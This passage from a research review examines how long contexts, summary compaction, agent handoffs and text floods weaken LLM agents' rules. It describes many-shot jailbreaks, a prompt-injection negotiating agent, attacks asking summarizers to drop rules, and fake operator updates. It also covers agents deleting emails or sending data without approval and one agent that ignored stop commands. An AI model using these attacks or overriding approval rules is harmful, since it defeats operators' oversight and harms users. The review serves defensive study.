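A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and attacks that ended with the model giving a proper answer. They assumed that the host strips the official role markers from user input, which forces an attacker to make up its own. On three of their four test sets, training removed the downward slope entirely, and the model became less likely to refuse harmless requests. They may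 have succeeded where the 2024 attempt failed because their training attacks were longer, with up to 65 examples instead of ten.

On the fourth set, the defense only reduced the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that it would begin to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times their model's context window, but it is about 3% of a million-token window.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest approach, which adds one fixed example, a harmful question with a refusal, after the user's request. They report that this substantially reduced successful attacks on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that examples in the context act like temporary fine-tuning. As they increased the number of bad examples from 1 to 16, two small models' internal representation of the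 same harmful question moved step by step from the region typical of harmful questions to the region typical of harmless ones.

That drift is good evidence of a cumulative effect, but the mathematics behind it is less convincing. The formula averages the influence of each example instead of adding it up, so more examples have more influence only if something else in the formula grows with their number.

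All these defenses rely on the model recognizing something it should refuse. A purchasing agent that reads a hundred examples of buyers accepting the first offer sees nothing harmful, and Ackerman and Panickssery deliberately preserved their model's ability to learn from harmless examples. There is little reason to expect these defenses to stop that kind of flood.

### When the examples come from another agent

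In the standard many-shot attack, the examples are in the model's own voice, so the context looks like a record of what the model has already done. Another agent usually can't write in the model's turns. Its text arrives as a message or a tool result, where the same examples are a report of what someone else did. Training gives models a reason to treat these two kinds of text differently because, as Ackerman and Panickssery explain, text in the assistant role is usually the model's own well-behaved output, while text from outside may contain anything.

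No published experiment appears to have compared how a model responds to increasing numbers of examples in messages labeled as another agent's with how it responds to the same examples in its own voice. Several studies have tested parts of this comparison.

Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". This changed the starting point of the curve but hardly changed its slope, and if anything the attack worked better. As the examples accumulated, the model's internal representations of the unfamiliar labels became more like those of the real ones. A model can apparently learn from a long enough text which speaker it is supposed to be. However, these texts were all scripts with an empty slot for the model to fill, and an ordinary message from a fellow agent has no such slot.

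Liu and colleagues tested the difference between an example and a report more directly. They presented eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports either as earlier responses to continue or as excerpts from documents. Then they asked unrelated questions and counted harmful answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the earlier responses produced 30 to 32 percentage points more harmful answers, and the documents produced almost none.

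An explicit request to continue in the same style removed that protection, raising the rate for the financial documents from 0% to 68%. With the same request, Gemini also followed bad examples about as readily in tool results as in its own earlier turns. Grok 4.1's rate for the financial examples was 35.2% when they were in its own turns but below 2% when they were in tool results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no difference between examples and documents even without the request. To influence a susceptible receiver, a sender may therefore need to ask it to imitate the examples. This evidence applies only indirectly to context flooding between agents, because eight examples are too few to count as a flood and a tool result isn't quite the same as a message from another agent.

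A model can also continue another agent's behavior as if it were its own. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini run a simulated investment fund. It was told to maximize profit, but drifted from that goal when stakeholders sent messages urging it to invest in greener companies. Newer models facing the same pressure from the start kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. When they instead took over after GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps, with its record presented as their own history, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal.

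The amount of history seemed to matter. In one variant, the fund was supposed to cut emissions first and then switch to profit. When the researchers lengthened the first phase from 16 steps to 32, most models drifted more, and only GPT-5.1 still recovered consistently. But these models inherited a portfolio along with the text. Many put new money into the right stocks without selling the old ones, which counts as drift but isn't clearly imitation. In a second setting, where the agent decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered fully.

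Live conversation with other agents is closer to the case this report covers. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), three agents talked and then chose whether to cooperate, over five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One agent had neutral instructions and answered yes-or-no questions about its traits before and after playing. In some games the other two had the same neutral instructions, and in others one was benevolent and one malicious.

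Llama 3.3 70B's score for Machiavellianism, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06 after games with neutral partners and by 0.36 after games with the mixed pair. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by 0.14 and 0.25, respectively. GPT-OSS-120B's barely moved, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell by nearly the same amount in both settings. Text from other agents can thus change how some models answer, even when it is attributed to those agents. But every game lasted five rounds, so the comparison doesn't show whether a more talkative partner would have had more influence.

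## Crowding out an agent's standing instructions

An agent can stop following a rule that is still in its context. Several recent experiments show this happening as contexts grow, but they give little support to the idea that the amount of text is enough by itself. The content of the added text and the model's training seem to matter more. (Rules can also disappear outright when a harness summarizes the context, which is a separate problem.)

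### Eight rules in a debugging session

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials on 12 models. Each model helped a software team investigate a server timeout. On the second turn, the user told it to read and acknowledge a policy file with eight formatting rules. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

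Three of the rules were requirements to produce something, and the other five were prohibitions on things the model might otherwise write. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3's reports followed each rule when Gamage added no extra text.

| Rule | Type | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | Requirement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status header | Requirement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
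| End with an audit marker | Requirement | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | Prohibition | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | Prohibition | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No markdown headers | Prohibition | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | Prohibition | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of "however" | Prohibition | 100% | 97% | 100% |

At turn 16, two thirds of the reports broke the rule on bullet points, but all of them included the incident number. An operator who monitored only the required outputs would have missed the violations.

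Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist is too broad, because most of the decline in compliance is in one rule. In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but compliance with the other four prohibitions never dropped below 90%. Qwen also included the audit marker, a requirement, in only 23% to 47% of its reports.

The difference more likely depends on whether a rule goes against a strong habit. Models readily use bullet points in an incident report, so a rule against them is probably harder to follow than a rule against the word "however", which they can easily do without. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a gap of 9.3 percentage points in compliance between coding rules that conflicted with a model's defaults and rules that didn't. It also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use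 Y", because the model has to suppress something it was about to write. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that in 27% of the cases where a model used a forbidden word, the prohibition itself had made that word more likely.

Prohibitions are sometimes the stronger kind of instruction, though. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models sets of rules that no answer could satisfy. When a prohibition clashed with a requirement, the models tended to follow the prohibition.

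Imitation may also explain part of the decline, since each reply with bullet points gives the model an example to copy. Replies with the incident number do the same. Gamage acknowledges this and proposes giving models a long history in which every reply obeyed the rules, but leaves that test for future work.

### What 20 tool descriptions added

The fall from 73% to 33% happened without any flooding, in a conversation that contained only the user's messages, the tool results and the model's replies. In a second arm of the experiment, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, over the last turns before the report. An attacker could do the same by registering extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, without writing any instructions.

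Gamage tracked individual rules in four models. Averaged over the six conversation lengths, their compliance with the bullet-point rule was:

| Model | No added text | 20 tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 40.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron 120B | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 99.0% |

The extra text made almost no difference for Mistral, the model in the headline result. Compliance at turn 5 was 50% with the extra text and 73% without it, but with 30 trials in each group that gap could be chance. By turn 25, compliance was 20% in both groups. Nemotron and Qwen, however, followed the rule much less often when they had the extra tools.

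A third arm tested whether the amount of text or its meaning was responsible. It replaced the cloud tools with 20 descriptions of monitoring probes, which were meant to be neutral. Gamage ran this control only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded only whether each report broke at least one of the eight rules. The cloud tools raised the share of reports that did so by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini and 7.3 in Llama. The probe descriptions reproduced 38% of the rise in Gemini and none of it in Llama, so Gamage attributes the remaining 62% in Gemini and the whole rise in Llama to meaning.

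This is evidence against volume as the main cause, especially since the neutral descriptions were longer than the cloud ones (620 tokens each, compared with 482). But the comparison doesn't fully separate volume from content, because descriptions of monitoring probes mean something to an agent that is investigating a server fault. The effect of the cloud tools also depended on timing. It had vanished in Llama by turn 20, and at turn 25 Gemini broke rules less often with the tools than without them. Nobody knows how neutral text would have affected Nemotron or Qwen, where the cloud tools had the clearest effect on a single rule.

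Gamage still attributes the failures to diluted attention, partly because token count predicted them in a regression and the number of turns didn't. However, the cloud tools added both tokens and meaning, so the regression can't separate their effects.

Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, both times by using bullet points. Gamage suggests that its training or architecture protects it, or that the hosting service keeps reinserting the system prompt. The last explanation doesn't fit the setup well, because the rules were in the policy file, not the system prompt.

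That detail also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about standing instructions, because the model might have followed the same rules for longer if they had been in the more trusted system message. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal hostnames", but didn't test whether compliance with the two decays at the same rate. Training may well make a model somewhat reluctant to reveal secrets, while it has no such reluctance about using bullet points.

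### Does distance weaken a rule?

There is some evidence that early text loses influence simply because more text follows it. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave language models two different prompts followed by identical text, then measured how far apart the models' internal states remained. After $t$ tokens, the difference had shrunk roughly in proportion to

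$$t^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models. If a model spread its attention evenly over the context, a fixed prompt's share of it would shrink with $\alpha = 1$. Ten times as much text would then leave a tenth of the share. With $\alpha = 0.6$, it leaves a quarter of the measured difference. The prompt's influence fades, but more slowly than its share of the text.

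Xiang's measurements cover small models and only about 2,000 tokens. A weaker trace also may not change behavior, because a rule needs only enough influence to outweigh whatever the model would otherwise do. Neutral text may have had so little effect in Gamage's experiment because it diluted the rules without encouraging the model to break them.

An older experiment by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), reported in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, supports this reading. It used a simulated investment fund like the one Menon and colleagues later adopted. The agents pursued profit for a while and then had to return to their main goal of cutting emissions. Most of them did worse at switching back when the first phase was longer. When the researchers replaced that phase with a single token repeated to the same length, the agents drifted much less, with one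 partial exception, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem.

Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with a nonsense sentence. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests imitation, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The agents ran on 2024 models, including GPT-4o. When Menon and colleagues repeated the basic goal switch with newer models and a 16-step first phase, the models hardly drifted, except for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

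### Safety rules in ordinary work

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested rules with real consequences. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. They move on to other things, and later the user asks the agent to resume the cleanup. The researchers ran 103 such scenarios with a short or a long history between the two requests, and with or without restating the rule when the task resumed. The long histories held about 6,000 tokens of harmless conversation over 56 to 160 turns.

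The table shows how often four of the seven models completed the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

This is the strongest evidence that a current model can neglect a safety rule that is still in its context. The long history alone didn't stop these four models from following the rule, since they followed it when the user restated it. But they didn't always apply it when it was far back in the conversation.

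The experiment doesn't show that 6,000 tokens of any kind would have the same effect, because the long histories also contained more turns and more changes of subject. Those might lead a model to interpret the approval rule as covering only the first cleanup. Nobody has compared these histories with a single 6,000-token message from another agent, which would add as much text without the extra turns or changes of subject.

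Small risks also add up over a long task. Suppose that at each of $n$ opportunities, an agent that has behaved safely so far has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of breaking the rule. The chance of at least one violation is then at least

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n$$

If the risk of failure at each opportunity is $\epsilon = 2\%$, the chance of at least one failure in fifty opportunities is 64%. A sender therefore gains by keeping an agent working for longer, even if its text doesn't raise the risk at any single step.

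### A flood that refusals survived

The failed flooding attack in *Overcoming State Inertia* suggests that refusals developers train into a model are harder to override. But that test consisted of only three attempts on a version of Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and the false updates filled only about 2.5% of its 128,000-token context window.

The model can behave very differently when the right answer exists only in its context. In another test in the paper, the text assigned an old value to a variable about 100 times over 16,000 tokens, then assigned a new value once near the end. When asked for the final value, the unmodified Phi-3.5 failed in 73% of 100 samples. After it was trained to favor recent updates, it failed in 22%.

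The second flood was longer and far more repetitive, so the contrast can't prove that training preserved the refusals. But it shows that a flood repeating a competing answer can overwhelm this model.

### Padding of up to 200,000 tokens

Much longer padding affects whether an agent can work at all. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens to harmful and harmless tasks that required several tool calls. They used the easiest versions, with detailed steps and a hint about which tool to call first, so that task difficulty wouldn't limit performance.

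When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast got much worse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and scored zero at 200,000, a tenth of its advertised context window. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks.

As the context grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in this test.

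Neither shift is good evidence of a change in safety. At the length where Grok refused least, it couldn't complete harmless tasks either, so a sender would have gained little from its lower refusal rate. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may also reflect general failure, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) found a similar pattern with harmless questions about an invented world. Recall stayed nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, but near a model's practical limit, its refusal rate rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%.

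The content and position of the padding mattered here too. GPT-4.1-nano performed best when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks, which compete with the real task. Padding also did more damage after the task description than before it. This makes agents that receive messages from others more vulnerable, since those messages normally arrive after the agent's instructions.

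### Length, rule type and training

Context length can explain why agents stop working at 100,000 tokens or more, but not which rules they break. GPT-5.5 neglected approval rules after 6,000 tokens, while GPT-5 kept refusing harmful requests after 150,000. Adding 10,000 tokens didn't change Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 25.

Rule type and training explain more of this. Training gives a refusal support in the model's weights that a rule about bullet points or one user's inbox lacks. Training also differs between models, which may be why Gemma kept to rules that Mistral broke in the same conversation. However, these comparisons involve different models and tasks. A clean test would compare a trained refusal with an operator's own rule in the same context, lengthened with the same text.

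If a rule exists only in the context, the obvious remedy is to restate it. Shen and colleagues built a system that finds the relevant earlier rule and adds it to the current task. In Qwen3.5-4B, this step alone cut unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%. A general reminder left them at 28.0%, so the harness has to identify the relevant rule.

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral, although none of the three arms tested this. A fixed schedule can also be too slow. The 7-turn interval for Qwen matches the trials without added text, but with the 20 tool descriptions, Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule was already down to 10% at turn 5.

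## Summaries and relays in delegation chains

A rule that loses influence in a long context is still in the context and can be restated. But when a harness replaces the early part of a context with a summary, or one agent briefs another, the summary or briefing may omit the rule entirely. The next agent's behavior then depends heavily on what the writer kept.

### One email rule, before and after a summary

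*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) describes an office assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. The rule is in a memory file, not in the system message. A user asks the assistant to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer, and it refuses. It then reads files and calls tools for a few thousand tokens, until the harness summarizes the older turns. The summary describes the state of the work but omits the rule. When the user asks again, the assistant emails the contract to the lawyer.

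Chen built nine tasks on this pattern and ran each three times on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Five tasks used a company's own rules, such as a $100 spending limit, and four used general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. A program checked whether the agent's final tool call had the forbidden effect. The table shows how often agents took the forbidden action in three of the conditions.

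| Model | No rule given | Rule, then compaction | Rule, bulk text, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% | 48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% | 37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% | 19% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 7% |
| All | 47% | 30% | 26% |

In a fourth condition, the full rule stayed in the context and no model broke it. A single compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 30%, almost two thirds of the rate for agents that never had a rule. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending request look normal, but with 27 episodes in each cell, the difference could be due to chance.

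The rule's absence from summaries explains the violations well. In a closer look at five of the models, the rule was missing from 315 of 405 summaries, some of them written under attack. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary omitted it and in none of the 90 cases when the summary included it. Length wasn't the cause, since GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens but did so 60% of the time with a summary that left the rule out. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero.

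Compaction raised violations of the company rules by 50 percentage points but violations of the safety norms by only 6, probably because training already discourages violating safety norms. Compaction made no difference when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. The 30% figure may be high for ordinary use, because Chen set a tight word limit on the summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%.

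### Why violations followed the summarizer

To find out whether the summary or the acting model was responsible, Chen had three models act on one another's summaries. Each cell shows the violation rate over 15 episodes with company rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

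GLM had seemed unaffected by compaction because its own summaries usually kept the rule. When it worked from another model's summary, it broke the rules in about half of the episodes. An agent that has never seen the company rule has no reason to refuse an ordinary request such as forwarding a contract to a lawyer.

Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, causes the failure. That slightly overstates the summarizer's role, since Claude broke the rules far less often than DeepSeek when both used DeepSeek's summaries. A more cautious agent can partly make up for a bad summary.

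Testing an agent alone is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will obey the rules when it acts on another agent's summary. An operator who gave each of these models the full rule would have seen no violations. But Chen didn't test a full delegation chain. The summary replaced the session's own history, whereas an agent in a chain would see another agent's report, might have its own copy of the company's rules, and might pass a shorter report to a third agent.

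### When a requirement becomes a caveat

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a delegation chain in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. A reviewer model read an office request and identified a missing approval, which it did in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment. Another step turned the review into a handoff note, and a separate executor chose an action based on the note without seeing the full policy.

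In one example, the reviewer reports that nobody may share a vendor summary until security staff approve it. The note still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that can wait, and the executor sends the summary. Executors took the forbidden action in 60.8% of episodes when the notes left the approval question to the next agent, and in none when the note stated the block directly.

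The researchers then restored the full description of the block to 64 damaged notes, which cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a related test with newly written notes, a label marking the action as blocked was enough by itself, while a statement that approval was missing left the rate at 73.4%. The next agent apparently needs to be told what it may not do, because it can't be relied on to infer this from an unmet condition.

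These rates don't show how often handoffs fail in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately produced notes that weakened the rule. The executor's default policy also let it proceed despite caveats. Prompting it to check for authorization cut forbidden actions to 1.6% with the same notes. To simulate a longer chain, the researchers had one model write all the intermediate stages in a single response.

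Details are also lost unintentionally. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a main agent had the information that uploaded documents would arrive in a field called "file_data" but left this out of its brief to a coding subagent. The subagent's program looked for other field names and never read the contract it was supposed to review. Reports back to the main agent can be just as incomplete. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a subagent that didn't report that it couldn't open a web page. The main agent then kept sending it requests that failed for the same reason.

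### Does more text make a rule likelier to disappear?

Chen's bulk-text condition was meant to test whether an adversary could push a rule out by volume alone. It produced violations in 26% of episodes overall, no more than ordinary compaction. The small samples for individual models show no consistent effect. Violations rose for the two most resistant models, from 0 to 2 of 27 episodes for GLM and from 1 to 5 for Gemini, but fell from 5 to 0 for Claude.

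The comparison leaves out the main advantage that volume would give a real sender. Chen's harness compacted the context in every episode, so the extra text could only compete for space in the summary. In a deployed agent it could also cause a compaction that would otherwise not have happened, and the baseline would then be 0%, not 30%. (A sender can also address the summarizer directly and ask it to omit rules, which worked on every model when Chen tried several wordings.)

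One incident fits this pattern. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete but wait for approval. In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Yue says this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent also ignored repeated commands to stop, which the lost instruction can't explain because those commands were new.

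Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the inbox task with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The model deleted nothing without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but made unapproved deletions in 30 afterward. The summary omitted the approval rule in 75 sessions, and 28 of those led to deletions, a rate of 37%, close to Chen's 38%.

Their larger experiment provides better evidence about volume. They inserted a rule at the start of a long record and compacted the record with various methods. With 10,000 tokens of tool-using agent work, retention reached about 90%. With 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept the rule only 36% of the time, even with the better of two prompts. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, so a longer record left less room for each part of it. A flooding sender could exploit this without mentioning the rule.

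Only 17% of rules survived across all the methods and settings, but the test was hard because most of the compacting models were small or open, and the inserted rules were often unrelated to the surrounding work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries preserved 81% of users' constraints in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped only 6% of statements about what to build, but 37% of instructions about what not to touch. The researchers suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task, and that they can continue without the prohibitions, though not correctly.

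Losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.9. Each summary draws on the one before, so later summaries can rarely restore an omitted rule. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7, a larger difference than any in the amount of text. These omissions didn't explain the cheating in this experiment because it began before the first summary.

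### Constraint pinning

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The harness stores the rules in a protected block, adds them back word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still present. The rules used about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning eliminated violations in all seven models, even with the bulk text present. It also didn't make agents needlessly strict. In a test with three models, agents completed 99% of permitted requests with the rule pinned and 90% with it in ordinary context.

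In Chen's comparison of compaction methods, cutting off the oldest turns without rewriting anything gave the highest violation rate, 38%. A method that kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule, gave 0%. These results suggest that violations depend on whether the text of the rule is kept, so any method that protects that text should have a similar effect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests instead that rewriting a context causes the loss of rules and that shortening it doesn't.

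Pinning requires a rule that the harness can identify and quote, so it can't cover expectations that nobody has written down. It can also fail when a later message appears to cancel the rule. A fake update in the operator's name raised violations from 0% to 17%, and labeling the pinned rule as protected only reduced them to 10%. Chen argues that a model can't reliably distinguish a real operator from an impostor when both reach it as text.

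Restating the rule after compaction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, doing so reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13.

Wang and colleagues used a small model to find rules automatically. It reads each user message and adds any rule to a list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The list captured over 90% of the rules. But in a delegation chain, the "user" that instructs a subagent is often another agent. If the main agent leaves the email rule out of its brief, a list built from that brief won't contain it. To prevent this, the harness would have to copy the rule from the original source to every agent in the chain.

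### Persuading a third agent through a second

Chains also affect how far an argument spreads. After testing persuasion between pairs of agents, Zhao and colleagues had agent A argue with agent B, which then argued with agent C. After hearing A, B answered the question and wrote its own argument for that answer rather than forwarding A's message. If A failed to convince B of the wrong answer, C usually heard an argument for a different answer.

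In one chain on factual questions, Qwen3-32B addressed Llama-3-8B, which then addressed Hunyuan-7B with reasoning off. Qwen persuaded Hunyuan 54.2% of the time directly but only 19.6% of the time through Llama. In a chain on matters of opinion, Hunyuan-7B with reasoning on replaced Qwen, and the persuasion rate was 63.9% directly and 65.5% through Llama.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to Llama's failure to reconstruct the rigorous argument that would convince the last agent. There is a simpler possibility. If we ignore the cases where C picks the target answer without hearing B argue for it, then

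$$P(\text{C adopts it}) = P(\text{B adopts it}) \times P(\text{C adopts it} \mid \text{B argues for it})$$

In an example with invented numbers, if B adopts the answer in 40% of trials and then convinces C in 49% of those, the chain succeeds in 19.6% of all trials. B's argument would be nearly as effective as A's, and most of the loss would come from B's refusals.

The paper's explanation for the rise on opinions is that Llama restated the argument in a style better suited to the last agent. That may be right, but a rise of 1.6 points on about 1,000 claims could easily be chance. The safer reading is that the relay left the influence almost unchanged. By the same formula, both steps must have succeeded at least about two thirds of the time.

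A second experiment had clearer gains. Llama-3-8B started every chain and DeepSeek-R1 was always the final target, with up to three other agents between them.

| Chain | Opinions | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| One intermediary | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Two intermediaries | 31.7% | 8.2% |
| Two, in a different order | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Three intermediaries | 21.2% | 5.7% |

Adding two intermediaries nearly tripled the persuasion rate on opinions, but the design doesn't show that relaying caused the increase. Adding an intermediary also changes which model sends DeepSeek the final message, and that model may be more persuasive than Llama. Having each intermediary argue with DeepSeek directly would test this explanation.

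### What gets through a relay

A receiver with its own evidence can correct some of what it is sent. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) used 32 cases to ask chains of three agents whether Taiwanese officials should be recalled. Every agent read the same official material, but only the first saw ten social media comments, most of them in favor of recall. On a scale from −1 to 1, the comments moved the first agent by 0.171, the second by 0.105 and the third by 0.078, which is 54% less than the first. When a receiver's own reading of the evidence conflicted with the view it was sent, it moved away from that view 42% of the time.

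The prompt probably encouraged this by telling agents to treat the previous view as a reference and form their own judgment. An agent that gets only a summary has much less to check it against.

The written reasons carried most of the remaining influence. Later agents drifted by 0.097 when they received the previous agent's rating, confidence and reasons, but by 0.021 when they received just the rating and confidence. Only 4.9% of the reasons repeated a specific claim from the comments, so an operator who searched the messages for suspicious claims would have found almost nothing. The comments seem to have influenced the agents through tone.

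Fifty comments from the sender moved the first agent less than ten did, and a hundred moved it about as much as ten. Ten comments chosen for their more extreme tone moved it twice as far as ten mild ones.

Relays can also be almost perfectly faithful. In Zeng (2026), *Faithful, Not Corrective*, agents passed along a brief of twelve facts, with instructions to reissue all of it. After six handoffs, a strong model retained at least 97% of the facts in every message format, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters retained 61% to 82%. When Zeng planted a wrong name partway through the small model's chains, it was still present at the end of 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format.

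The relay's task therefore matters as much as the number of handoffs. An agent told to copy everything would probably pass on a flooding sender's text as well as the useful facts. An agent that writes its own argument, as in the chains of Zhao and colleagues, would probably leave out meaningless padding but could still pass on a conclusion it had accepted partly because of that padding. They didn't add padding to their chains, so its effect on the last agent remains untested.

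## Negotiation and online markets between agents

Agents negotiating with each other have a reason to mislead, whereas agents in a delegation chain usually work for the same person, so a misleading summary there is normally an accident. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). If sellers could get better prices by sending long messages, they would have good reason to do so.

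Published experiments on bargaining agents have compared tactics, changed the number of options, and looked at which offer arrived first, but none appears to have varied message length. Some of these factors made a large difference with very little text, which suggests that flooding may not be the easiest way to exploit a bargaining agent.

### A tournament of 180,000 negotiations

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MIT competition that produced the largest body of data. In it, 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its prompt began with an instruction to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. Differences in results therefore came mostly from what the participants wrote.

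In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, so the number of negotiations was

$$254 \times 253 + 3 \times (197 \times 196) = 180{,}098$$

In the furniture negotiations, one side's gain was the other's loss. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could do well by conceding on the issues they cared less about. The organizers scored each agent on the value it won for itself, the total value for both sides, the impression it left on its counterpart, and how few messages it needed to reach a deal.

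GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness. Warm agents reached deals more often. In the contract negotiations they also earned more points, since an agent that walked away got only 500 of a possible 3,500. But when they reached a deal, they got less out of it than colder agents, while dominant agents got more. Warmth seems to have helped by preventing breakdowns. These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects.

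One of the agents that won the most value for itself used prompt injection. Its author called it "Inject+Voss", after the negotiation writer Chris Voss. The injected text got the opposing agent to reveal what it might be willing to offer. If the opponent then made a worse offer than that, the agent asked one of Voss's questions, "how am I supposed to do that?" It ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on opponents, which hurt its overall result.

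The agent that earned the most points on the contracts relied on a lot of text to prepare for bargaining, but its opponent never had to read it. Its instructions were to analyze the roles, prices and likely priorities at length beforehand and to hide the analysis. It also left the second-best impression of any agent in the competition.

Vaccaro and colleagues recorded words per message and messages per negotiation but didn't experimentally vary either. Negotiations averaged about 7 messages in the table exercise, where 75% ended in a deal, and about 20 in the rental contract exercise, where 63% did. This doesn't show that talking more prevents agreement, because the rental contract was the most complex exercise and agents that can't agree tend to keep talking.

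The messages were also short. In their cost calculations, the organizers estimated GPT-4o-mini's output at 656 tokens for a chair negotiation and 1,165 for a rental negotiation, or roughly 60 tokens per message. Twenty messages of that length contain less text than a single long message in most of the padding experiments.

### Injected instructions against ordinary pressure

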